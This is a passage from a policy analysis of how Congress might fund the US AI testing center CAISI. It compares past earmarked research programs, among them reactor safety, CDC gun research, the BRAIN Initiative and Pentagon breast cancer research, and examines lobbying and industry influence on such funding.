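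Still, the office outlasted the breeder program that had competed with it. Congress ended funding for the main breeder project in 1983, while NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2010) describes the office as still operating 35 years after it opened. A legal mandate and a separate employer kept the research going but did not guarantee the size of its budget.

The nuclear case resembles AI in one important way, since the Commerce Department both promotes American AI and houses CAISI, which tests it. But the AEC could refuse to license a reactor, while CAISI depends on companies' cooperation. The 1974 remedy also went well beyond a budget line. Its nearest equivalent among current AI proposals is probably H.R. 9363's study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Moving CAISI to another Commerce Department office or to the White House would not separate testing from promotion.

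### Gun violence research

Reactor safety research lost money to a program its managers preferred, and gun violence research lost money because an organized lobby wanted the research stopped.

In the mid-1990s, the injury center at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was spending about $2.6 million a year on gun research. Some studies it funded linked keeping a gun at home to a higher risk of homicide, and the National Rifle Association (NRA) lobbied against the program. In 1996 Congress cut $2.6 million from the center's budget, then provided the same amount for work on brain injuries. The spending law also barred the center from using its money to "advocate or promote gun control".

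The clause did not ban research, but officials could not be sure when a finding about the danger of guns would count as promoting gun control, and the whole center might have lost its funding if they guessed wrong. The CDC largely withdrew from the field for more than 20 years. In 2018 Congress explained, in the instructions accompanying a spending law, that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, but it provided no money for that research that year.

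Gun research had no budget line of its own in 1996, but opponents worked out how much the CDC was spending on it and got Congress to cut exactly that amount. This case counts against the idea that a lump sum can hide an unpopular program.

Congress restored the funding in fiscal 2020 as a named sum of $25 million, split equally between the CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Adjusted for inflation, that was nearly six times the amount it had removed. The 1996 clause stayed in force. Congress passed both the restriction and the new money as parts of large spending packages, an approach that helped each side once.

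The gun research money has survived repeated attempts to remove it. For fiscal 2026, the administration proposed closing the CDC's entire injury center, according to Hill Heat's *Markup of FY26 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies* (2025). The House bill provided nothing for gun research, while the Senate version kept the money, according to *House Republicans defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2025) by Giffords, a gun violence prevention group that urged lawmakers to adopt the Senate version. The final 2026 law appears to have kept the CDC's share at $12.5 million, since NACCHO, which represents local health departments, reports a cut from that level in the next House bill.

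That next bill, for fiscal 2027, would again end the research. The House Appropriations Committee approved it 34 to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. The bill's critics give different figures for the cut. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Summary* lists the CDC's half, $12.5 million, while Giffords' *House Republicans advance bill to defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2026) counts the full $25 million. The Senate committee released its own bill on November 16, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026), and the two chambers still have to agree.

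Funding the research as a named sum has made it an easy target for cuts, but it has also made each attempt to cut it obvious within days. Giffords can tell its supporters how much money is at risk and which chamber's bill would keep it.

Funding also gains some formal standing when Congress specifies a dollar amount for it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* for 2027 defines a "program, project, and activity" as anything with a dollar amount in a spending law or its accompanying reports. Agencies must list each such item in the spending plans that serve as the baseline for later changes. A report that praised gun research without specifying an amount would not give it this standing.

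Gun research has kept its separate funding so far, but the amount has not grown. It was still $25 million in fiscal 2026, worth about a fifth less than in 2020 after inflation. CAISI's smaller budget has followed the same pattern.

AI safety research doesn't yet have an opponent as determined as the NRA was in 1996. Most companies cooperate with CAISI, and the administration wants to expand it. But Congress could easily write a restriction like the 1996 clause for AI. If it barred CAISI from using its money to "promote AI regulation", staff might hesitate to publish any evidence that a model was dangerous, since almost any such finding could support a case for regulation. A separate budget line would not prevent this, because Congress could put the line and the restriction in the same bill.

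### The BRAIN Initiative

Neither of these problems affected the BRAIN Initiative, NIH's program to develop tools for studying the brain. It had support from both parties, no organized opponents, and money that Congress had scheduled ten years ahead, but it still lost more than half of its budget in two years.

The NIH BRAIN Initiative has two streams of funding. The first, called the base, consists of line items in the budgets of ten NIH institutes and centers. The second came from the 21st Century Cures Act, a broad 2016 health law that set a different amount for each year from fiscal 2017 to 2026. The initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* gives the figures through 2025, and The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in bad NIH funding bill* gives the split between the two streams for 2026.

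| Fiscal year | Base | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |

In 2023 the initiative's Cures Act funding rose by $298 million, and Congress cut its base funding by $238 million, which appropriators could then spend on something else. About 80% of the increase therefore replaced base funding. The initiative still gained $60 million that year, so its supporters had little reason to complain.

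A year later, the Cures Act money fell by $278 million, as the schedule required. Congress left the base at $230 million, so the initiative's total funding fell by the same amount. From 2023 to 2026, the initiative received $1,832 million from both streams. It would have received $1,872 million if Congress had kept the base at its 2022 level and provided no Cures Act money at all. Measured against that level, Congress cut the base by $40 million more than the Cures Act provided over the four years.

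This comparison assumes that Congress would otherwise have kept the base steady, which is uncertain. The base might never have reached $468 million without the attention the 2016 law brought. But the episode is strong evidence that reserving money for research does little good if Congress can cut other funding for the same work.

The schedule did further harm in fiscal 2025. Congress extended 2024 funding levels, which would normally have protected the initiative from a cut that year, but it added an exception that lowered Cures Act funding to the amount authorized for 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this took $280 million from brain research and precision medicine. The BRAIN Initiative lost $81 million of that, and precision medicine lost about $199 million. Congress cut this funding to match an authorized amount, whereas NSF's supporters have had little success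 using authorized amounts to raise its budget.

The 2026 increase also came mostly from the Cures Act's funding schedule, which added $104 million, while the base rose by $4 million. The Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) cited the result as one sign of strong bipartisan support for research, but the Cures Act money was due to end with that fiscal year. Unless Congress raises the base, the initiative will have about $234 million in 2027, roughly a third of what it had in 2023.

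In the spring of 2026, 150 organizations asked Congress for $468 million for the BRAIN Initiative, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. That equals the program's base funding in 2022 and is double its base in 2026. Although the end date of the Cures Act money had been known for ten years, supporters now have to ask Congress to double the base in a single year, partly to recover money that Congress removed in 2023, when total funding was still rising.

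In one respect, the BRAIN Initiative is a more useful warning for AI safety research than gun research is, because its funding could fall without anyone being hostile to it. Suppose Congress passed a large AI law that gave CAISI $50 million a year for five years. Appropriators could then stop providing the center's regular funding of $10 million a year, and CAISI would still look much better off. When the five years ended, it would have no regular funding left. Advocates would need to watch the regular funding in the first year, when hardly anyone has a reason to check it because the total is growing.

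A sudden drop in funding may do more harm in AI than in some other fields, because testing centers need skilled people, whom companies will hire as soon as a government program looks unstable. A steady $20 million a year might therefore buy more useful research than $40 million one year and nothing the next.

### Whether reserved money replaces ordinary money

The BRAIN Initiative is only one program, so its 80-cent figure could be unusual. State lotteries allow a broader comparison because many states promise the profits to schools, while others put them into the general budget.

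Suppose a state plans to spend $1 billion on schools, and a new lottery brings in $100 million that the law reserves for them. Lawmakers can legally give schools the lottery money and take away $100 million of ordinary tax money, so the schools still have $1 billion. Since schools cost far more than a lottery brings in, economists would normally expect the reservation not to change total school spending.

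Evans and Zhang (2007), in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, found that earmarking made some difference to school funding. They used data from 1976 to 2000 on the 38 states that had lotteries, 16 of which reserved the profits for primary and secondary schools. They estimated how much school funding changed with each additional dollar of lottery profit, accounting for lasting differences between states, such as one state's habit of spending more on education.

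When a state reserved its lottery profits for schools, 50 to 70 cents of each dollar reached local school districts, compared with about 30 cents when the profits went into the general fund. Reserving the money therefore added roughly 20 to 40 cents per dollar. Districts spent at least 80 percent of the lottery money they received on schools, so each reserved dollar led to at least 40 to 56 cents of school spending.

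An earlier study, *Does Earmarking Matter?* (Novarro 2002), reached a similar answer. It estimated that a dollar reserved for education raised education spending by about 36 cents more than an unreserved dollar, and by 60 cents more than a lottery dollar reserved for some other purpose. So an earmark seems to influence lawmakers even when they could easily get around it, perhaps because voters expect to see the money arrive.

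A later study is less encouraging. In *Education's gambling problem*, Jones (2013) compared budget changes in 12 states that began reserving lottery money for education between 1989 and 2008 with those in other states. Total state revenue rose by about 3 percent. Education spending did not rise significantly, but spending on everything else rose by 5.6 percent.

This contradicts Evans and Zhang less than it seems to. Jones asked whether total education spending rose after a state adopted an education lottery, while Evans and Zhang asked what happened to each extra dollar in states that already had a lottery. Jones's estimate, a fall of about 1 percent, is also imprecise, since the usual margin of error runs from a fall of 7 percent to a rise of 5 percent. By Jones's figures, an average lottery brings in the equivalent of roughly 5 percent of an average state's education spending. If half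 of that had reached education, the study might easily have missed it. When Jones looked only at schools and used the earlier study's years, the effect was positive too.

Jones's more original finding is that private donations to education nonprofits fell by about 8 percent after a state introduced an education lottery. The nonprofits had not cut back on fundraising, and the drop tended to be larger where states seemed to advertise the lottery more. Jones concluded that donors gave less because they had heard about the new public money.

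This could matter for AI safety research, which depends heavily on private donors. A foundation that sees Congress announce $100 million for the field may decide that its own money would do more good elsewhere, even if Congress has only authorized the spending. Professional funders probably read budgets more carefully than households do, so they may be harder to mislead. They may also move their money faster once they conclude that the government has taken over funding the field.

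Reserved money can also change the mix of spending within a field. Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue* describes a study of state support for higher education from 1990 to 2009. By the second year after states reserved lottery money for higher education, their appropriations to colleges had risen by about 5 percent. Merit-based scholarships also grew, but need-based aid fell by about 12 percent. The researchers suggest that lawmakers may have been responding to wealthier voters.

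A reserved sum for "AI testing" could have a similar result if it paid for popular evaluations of Chinese models while NSF funded fewer studies of how to control AI systems. Total spending would be higher, but the research that most needed public money could shrink. Much depends on how narrowly Congress defines what the money is for.

Congress could also require that new money add to existing funding, as it does for federal aid to schools with many poor children. For AI, a law could make CAISI's new money available only if NIST kept its other safety work at the previous year's level. That would restrain NIST but would do little to restrain Congress, which cut the BRAIN Initiative's base funding and can change the rule in the next spending law.

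The lottery studies are only a rough guide to how much existing money a new AI safety fund would replace. Schools are popular and have large budgets, and a state can hide a small cut to them within normal yearly changes. CAISI's $10 million budget is so small that a new fund could replace all of it, but that also limits the loss to $10 million. If Congress reserved $100 million for AI safety and withdrew the center's entire existing budget, the center would have $90 million more than before, at least until the new fund expired.

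### How often programs die

Advocates of separate funding also assume that a program is hard to end once it exists. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tested this in a 2010 study of all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. They asked whether later Congresses were more likely to cut or end a program the more their party makeup differed from that of the Congress that created it.

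They found that programs were often cut, changed or ended, and more often when control of Congress changed parties. Howell rejected the common belief that programs basically last forever. The number of programs that ended jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration. That year's budget reconciliation law, the same kind of package that rescued the development banks, merged dozens of grant programs into a few broad ones, ending their separate funding.

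The study is better evidence about politics than about budget lines, because it covers programs that were visible enough to count and doesn't compare them with similar work funded inside lump sums. The Indian Health Service's project for children with disabilities had no statute of its own, and a count of programs might have missed both its start and its end. Some endings may also be less serious than they look, since an agency can continue the same work under another name.

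The gun research line fits the pattern well. Congress created it when Democrats controlled the House, and House Republicans have since tried to remove it. The BRAIN Initiative fits less well, since its budget fell because of a funding schedule and a cut to its base, not a partisan attack.

If the study's pattern holds, programs that Republicans created alone will face the greater risk once Democrats take over Congress in January 2027. CAISI has drawn support from both parties and has survived one change of president, so it may be fairly safe from the change in Congress. The new majority could pass a much larger safety program with few Republican votes if it found a way past the filibuster and a veto. But that program would be more exposed the next time Republicans won control, even if Congress had carefully reserved money for it.

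## Who lobbies for safety research money

A program that outlives the Congress that created it usually has supporters who lobby each new Congress to keep funding it. Advocates of a separate budget line often argue that it will create such supporters, because once Congress names a sum for AI safety research, the recipients will have a reason to defend it.

Somebody has to win a separate budget line before anyone can receive money from it, so the people who campaign for it need some other reason to care. Grantees, program staff and contractors come later, and the program's design largely determines how many of them there are and whether they can lobby. The Defense Department's breast cancer research program has had both kinds of supporter since the early 1990s, so its history helps distinguish what each can do.

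### Breast cancer research in the defense budget

In 1991, activists founded the National Breast Cancer Coalition. Its first president was Fran Visco, a Philadelphia lawyer diagnosed with the disease at 39. The Los Angeles Times' *Women Warriors* (1995) recounts that the coalition held hearings on how much money researchers needed, then asked Congress to add $300 million a year to the existing budget of about $90 million. Professional societies and the National Cancer Institute called the figure outlandish, according to The Cancer Letter's *How 1960s activism shaped the movement that resulted in the DOD*. The senators who funded NIH found another $80 million and told Visco they could not go higher without taking money from research on other diseases.

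The defense budget had more room, but a 1990 budget rule required a supermajority to move defense money to domestic programs. Senator Tom Harkin had already failed twice to shift billions of dollars to programs for women and children. A third attempt, which included $210 million for breast cancer research, also failed. Senator Alfonse D'Amato then proposed transferring 1 percent of the military's research budget and lost by a smaller margin. Harkin avoided the supermajority requirement by leaving the $210 million in the defense budget and having the Army spend it on breast cancer research, which needed only a simple majority. Several senators who had at first abstained switched to "yes" because it was an election year and nobody wanted a recorded vote against breast cancer research.

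The program ended up in the Pentagon because of a voting rule. The Army had received $25 million the year before to screen for and diagnose breast cancer among military women and family members, but it had not asked for a program eight times as large. Congress funded the program as a separately named sum inside one of its largest spending bills, so the campaign used both strategies that AI safety advocates now debate.

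The coalition also got more than it asked for, at least in the first year. NIH's spending on breast cancer rose from $100 million in fiscal 1991 to $229 million in fiscal 1993, and the Army's $210 million was in addition to that. Appropriators did not use the new budget line as a reason to cut the old funding, though they later did with the BRAIN Initiative.

Campaigners won all this before the program had a single grantee. The Army soon received 2,700 applications worth $2 billion, and it made its first 334 awards in 1994. Early appropriations swung from $25 million in fiscal 1994 to $150 million in 1995 and a planned $75 million for 1996. The new Republican majority tried to cancel the 1995 money, and Defense Secretary William Perry announced that he would withhold funds, but he relented after the White House chief of staff sent him a letter of reprimand. Visco gave up her law practice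 to lobby full time. Colonel Irene Rich, who ran the program, could describe its work to members of Congress but had to stay out of the political fights.

As their numbers grew, the beneficiaries became more useful as lobbyists. The Department of Defense's *Breast Cancer Research Program* counts 3,217 awards through fiscal 2001 and more than 1,500 people at a 2002 research meeting. In 2016, Senator John McCain, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, tried to limit the Pentagon's medical research to work with a direct military purpose. Stars and Stripes' *Senate rejects restrictions on $1 billion in DOD medical research* (2016) reports that so many advocates and grant recipients called McCain's office to object that he predicted defeat. The Senate voted 66 to 32 to remove his restrictions, and ProPublica's *Senate Vote 90* shows that 22 Republicans voted for removal. Disabled American Veterans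 also campaigned against the restrictions, and it might have had less reason to defend the same research at NIH.

### The cut of 2025

By 2024, breast cancer was one of 35 programs in the Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs. The president's budget never requests money for these programs, but Congress adds it each year. Members are "frequently lobbied" to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs Funding for FY2026* (2026).

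In March 2025, Congress cut the total by 57 percent in the stopgap law that funded the rest of the fiscal year. The figures below come from CDMRP, which manages the programs. Those for 2024 and 2025 are from its *2025 Annual Report* (2025), and those for 2026 are from a news release (2026).

| Program | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | $150 million | $130 million | $145 million |
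| Prostate cancer | $110 million | $75 million | $75 million |
| Melanoma | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Kidney cancer | $50 million | $0 | $15 million |
| Pancreatic cancer | $15 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Brain injury and psychological health | $175 million | $0 | $40.5 million |
| All programs | $1,509 million | $650 million | $1,270 million |

Advocates had fought the cut. Roll Call's *Fears grow about plan to cut Pentagon medical research fund* (2025) describes a statement by Visco and lobbying by a consortium of more than 60 research organizations, whose coordinator warned that China would fill the gap in medical research. The advocates lost the vote, and 23 programs got nothing that year, though funding for breast cancer research fell by only 13 percent.

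Nobody seems to have published the reasons for the difference. The programs' managers worked from tables that accompanied the law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs Funding for FY2025* found no explanatory statement with guidance on topics. Military need doesn't explain the difference well, since Congress dropped the brain injury program and kept melanoma. The breast cancer lobby may have helped, but pancreatic cancer also had an advocacy group and still lost its whole budget line. Congress also widened the list of topics in two general programs that year, so some of the researchers who lost a program could apply there instead.

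The recovery is better evidence for the value of allies. Within a year Congress was funding 34 programs again, and pancreatic cancer research received more than it had lost. A budget line without a lobby might well have stayed at zero. But thirty years of skilled lobbying have only kept the breast cancer program alive, not made it grow. Its $145 million for 2026 buys less than a third of what $210 million bought in 1993. For fiscal 2027, the National Breast Cancer Coalition's *Legislative Priority #1* asks for $150 million, the same amount as in 2024.

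### How much lobbying moves research money

One program can't show what lobbying achieves in general, because nobody knows what Congress would have done without Visco. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best compared 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. She matched NIH and Pentagon spending on each disease with death counts, the tax records of disease nonprofits, and lists of the congressional hearings at which advocates testified. The University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded* describes the data.

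Best found that each additional $1,000 of lobbying was associated with $25,000 more research money the next year. #MEAction, a patient group for chronic fatigue syndrome, quoted this result in a fundraising appeal, *Research* (2018), along with a supporter who hoped to see a donation multiplied 25 times. A reader replied that NIH funding for the disease had just fallen.

The reader had a point, because the ratio describes an association and not a return on investment. A group may lobby harder when a discovery has already made new funding likely. NIH's budget was also growing rapidly in the years Best studied, as she pointed out, so Congress could reward advocates without taking much from anyone else. If the ratio applied to CAISI, $400,000 of lobbying could double the center's $10 million budget. That budget has been flat for three years, which doesn't suggest that doubling it would be so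 easy.

Best also found that advocates changed how Congress judged diseases they did not represent. After AIDS activists won large increases, other groups began to compare funding per patient or per death. The Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* (2012) describes an early case from 1984, when the breast cancer advocate Rose Kushner complained that NIH was spending about $11,000 per AIDS patient and $400 per breast cancer patient. Policymakers adopted "dollars per death" as a standard and pressed NIH to follow it, although NIH officials preferred scientific criteria. Over time, funding tracked deaths more closely. Critics later used the same kind of comparison to argue against reserving a fixed tenth of the NIH budget for AIDS research.

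Policymakers also came to see patients, rather than scientists or the general public, as the beneficiaries of funding, so whether patients seemed to deserve help began to matter. Funding for lung and liver cancer, which many people associate with smoking and drinking, rose less than expected from their death tolls. Money also shifted away from diseases that mainly affect Black Americans and from those that mainly affect women, with breast cancer the main exception among the latter.

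These losses were mostly in shares of the budget. Best's dissertation, *Illnesses as Interests*, found that one group's gains tended to spill over to others as total funding grew, so disease advocacy was not a zero-sum contest. The Pentagon programs fit this pattern. In 1995 politicians feared that other groups would demand the same treatment as breast cancer, and those groups did. According to CDMRP's *Funding Summary*, prostate and ovarian cancer had their own budget lines from 1997, and breast cancer accounts for less than a quarter of the $19.7 billion that Congress had provided by 2024.

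"Dollars per death" would be a poor measure for AI safety research, because much of the research concerns disasters that have not happened. Its advocates need a different one, and they may have found it in a comparison with the British institute, whose budget is several times CAISI's. That comparison only helps programs that have a foreign counterpart, so it would do little for an NSF grant program on controlling AI systems.

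### From lobbying to a grant

A second study, *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (Hegde and Sampat, 2015), traced the agency's funding for 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008. About 50 organizations reported lobbying on research into at least one of these diseases. The study controlled for lasting differences between diseases and for changes that affected all diseases in the same year.

When groups spent more on lobbying, congressional committees wrote more "soft earmarks" the following year. These are passages in committee reports that urge NIH to support research on a disease. The Supreme Court declined to enforce this kind of report language in *Lincoln v. Vigil*. Soft earmarks still predicted more money through grant competitions that NIH announces on a chosen subject, though they had no clear relationship with grants for projects that scientists propose themselves. In Hegde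 and Sampat's appendix, the estimated effect of earmarks is about three and a half times as large for announced competitions, and lobbying has no measurable effect on grants except through earmarks.

NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* puts the overall effect of lobbying at a modest 3 to 15 percent of NIH's new spending on rare diseases. The study does not prove that lobbying caused even that much. The economists accounted for deaths and scientific publications, but a promising result that had not yet produced many papers could have encouraged the lobbyists, the committee and NIH at the same time.

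Groups lobbied more as deaths rose, and lobbying was more closely tied to funding changes where the science offered better opportunities. The researchers did not conclude that lobbying corrupts science. Some lobbyists may simply have told Congress where money would be useful.

The study suggests that weak report language can work for AI safety if somebody follows up on it. A committee could urge NSF to hold a grant competition on AI safety but could not compel it. However, NSF has held such competitions before and would know that the same people would ask about it the next year. The same language would have less effect on a general NSF program in which researchers choose their own subjects.

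### The coalition for federal AI testing

Several kinds of organizations lobby for AI testing money. On April 21, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signers wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and of the subcommittee that funds NIST. The signers included AI safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI, two universities (Carnegie Mellon and UC Berkeley), the software company Workday, a software trade association, and the consumer group Public Knowledge. No developer of the most advanced models signed in its own name.

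The signers asked Congress to raise funding for NIST as a whole, including its AI work. They mentioned CAISI's $10 million but did not propose a new figure for the center. Their main argument was that NIST's work on testing, security and interpretability would maintain "the United States' edge" in AI. They also wrote about risks and protecting the public from harm, but the word "safety" appears only in one signer's name.

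The letter combines the two strategies. Its signers single out a program, as supporters of a separate line would, but ask for a larger general budget on grounds of competitiveness. This probably made the letter easier to sign for organizations that may have no strong view about CAISI, such as a software company that uses NIST's standards or a university that works with its laboratories.

But Congress could grant the request without helping safety research. Earmarks made up more than a third of NIST's 2026 funding, and another large round of them would raise the agency's total without increasing CAISI's funding. Visco's coalition asked for a specific amount for a specific disease, so everyone could tell whether it had succeeded.

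The coalition is also small and lobbies for other things. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation organized a similar letter the year before with about two dozen signers, and that it also lobbies for shared computing power and for the bureau that enforces export controls on chips. By comparison, the American Society of Hematology's *ASH and 200 Groups Urge House Appropriators to Support Increased CDMRP Funding* (2026) reports that 200 groups supported that year's request for the Pentagon's medical programs.

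The AI testing center, CAISI, does have supporters elsewhere. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market think tank the Manhattan Institute, argued that the center had the right focus and needed more capacity. It appeared on the day the House Science Committee approved the bill to write CAISI into law. By August, OpenAI had also asked policymakers for more money and support for the center, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Support from conservatives and from a company the center tests matters a good deal under a Republican president who dislikes regulation.

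Philanthropy also supports some of the advocacy. Coefficient Giving, for example, funds Transformer. Such funding lets people argue for government research without expecting a government grant themselves. But they are vulnerable if a few large donors change their minds, whereas the breast cancer coalition could draw on patients and their families in every congressional district.

### A cause without patients

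The largest difference between AI safety and a disease is in who benefits from the research. When Visco was building her campaign, about 182,000 American women a year were learning that they had breast cancer. Each of them knew that the research might help her, and a senator who voted against it could expect to meet some of them. Safer AI would benefit almost everyone a little, or a great deal if it prevented a catastrophe, but few people can say that a particular experiment would save them. When a benefit is spread this widely, most people leave the lobbying to others.

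Pancreatic cancer may be a closer comparison than breast cancer. As Best noted, its patients often die too soon to tell their stories. Yet relatives have organized on their behalf, and the disease has had its own line in the Pentagon budget in most years since 2020. People already harmed by AI systems, and their families, could similarly become advocates. They would probably ask for research on the harms they had suffered, such as fraud or dangerous advice from a chatbot. Research on keeping a future model under human control would still depend on people who worry about the problem before it causes harm.

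CAISI also creates few of the supporters that a separate budget line is supposed to produce. It spends much of its money on staff, and federal employees, like Colonel Rich, can't lead a campaign for their own budget. The Army spread its breast cancer money across thousands of grants, and the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which Congress keeps saving, pays for centers around the country. If a safety program gave grants to universities in 30 states, its advocates could call on the senators from those states. But such a program might be worse at testing models, which takes a concentrated team, expensive computing and, for some dangers, security clearances. Congress could fund both, but advocates would then have two budget lines to defend.

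### When the tested company wants the tester funded

AI companies could supply some of the missing support, since they have a more direct interest in CAISI than most voters do. A government test can reassure a company's customers at taxpayers' expense, and the center can draw on secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that the company lacks. A company may also hope that a respected voluntary tester will make Congress less eager to create a regulator.

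That last motive should worry people who want safety research for its own sake. Medical advocacy shows the risk, since patient groups often take money from companies with a stake in what they say. Public Citizen's *PhRMA Grant Universe* describes billions of dollars in grants from drug companies and their trade group to advocacy organizations. The Intercept's *New Report Exposes Patient Advocacy Groups as a Big Pharma Scam* (2016), which is hostile to these groups, reports a study that found people from drug or biotechnology companies on the boards of at least 15 of them.

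Patient groups submitted 43 percent of the public comments on the House version of the 21st Century Cures Act, the law that gave the BRAIN Initiative its temporary money. The Intercept's view was that Congress was trading a few years of extra research funding for a permanent weakening of drug approval. Many patients sincerely wanted faster approvals, so the groups were not necessarily acting for the industry. But the bargain resembles the Great American AI Act, which would have authorized more money for CAISI while blocking state laws on AI development. A company could support both parts of such a deal and accurately call itself a supporter of safety funding.

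Influence over the research itself could be harder to notice. Companies might welcome tests for bioweapons risks, which they would like help with, but be less enthusiastic about research on whether a model hides its intentions from its developer. Even if nobody suppressed any research, the center's managers could learn to favor projects that brought companies' cooperation over those that brought complaints to Congress.

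The reply is that a program without powerful allies may not survive to do any research, independent or not. Gun violence research lost its funding in 1996 because its opponent was better organized. AI safety groups have not yet won a larger appropriation for CAISI by themselves. The companies also know things that Congress needs to hear, such as which dangers they are starting to see in unreleased models. CAISI is small, so turning down OpenAI's support for a larger budget would be a poor way to protect it.

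The reply is convincing about the size of the budget but much less convincing about who decides how to spend it. The breast cancer program partly separated the two. Scientists first scored each proposal on its merits, and a panel that included patients then chose among the good ones according to what the field needed. The Pentagon's programs still work this way. According to the 2025 report, 95 patients and other community members served on the panels that choose proposals, and 640 served on the scientific panels. The separation was imperfect, since Visco sat on the panel that divided the money she had lobbied for, but she had no product whose sales depended on the results.

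An AI version could let companies lobby for the total budget and advise on technical questions, while people with no financial stake in the models chose the research. A legal duty to publish would matter even more, because outsiders could then see whether unwelcome subjects were being dropped. Company support has not yet been tested under such a duty. OpenAI endorsed more money for a center that had stopped publishing its assessments, and it might withdraw that support after a public report that one of its own models was too dangerous to release. The company could then turn to private evaluators, whose access it can limit.
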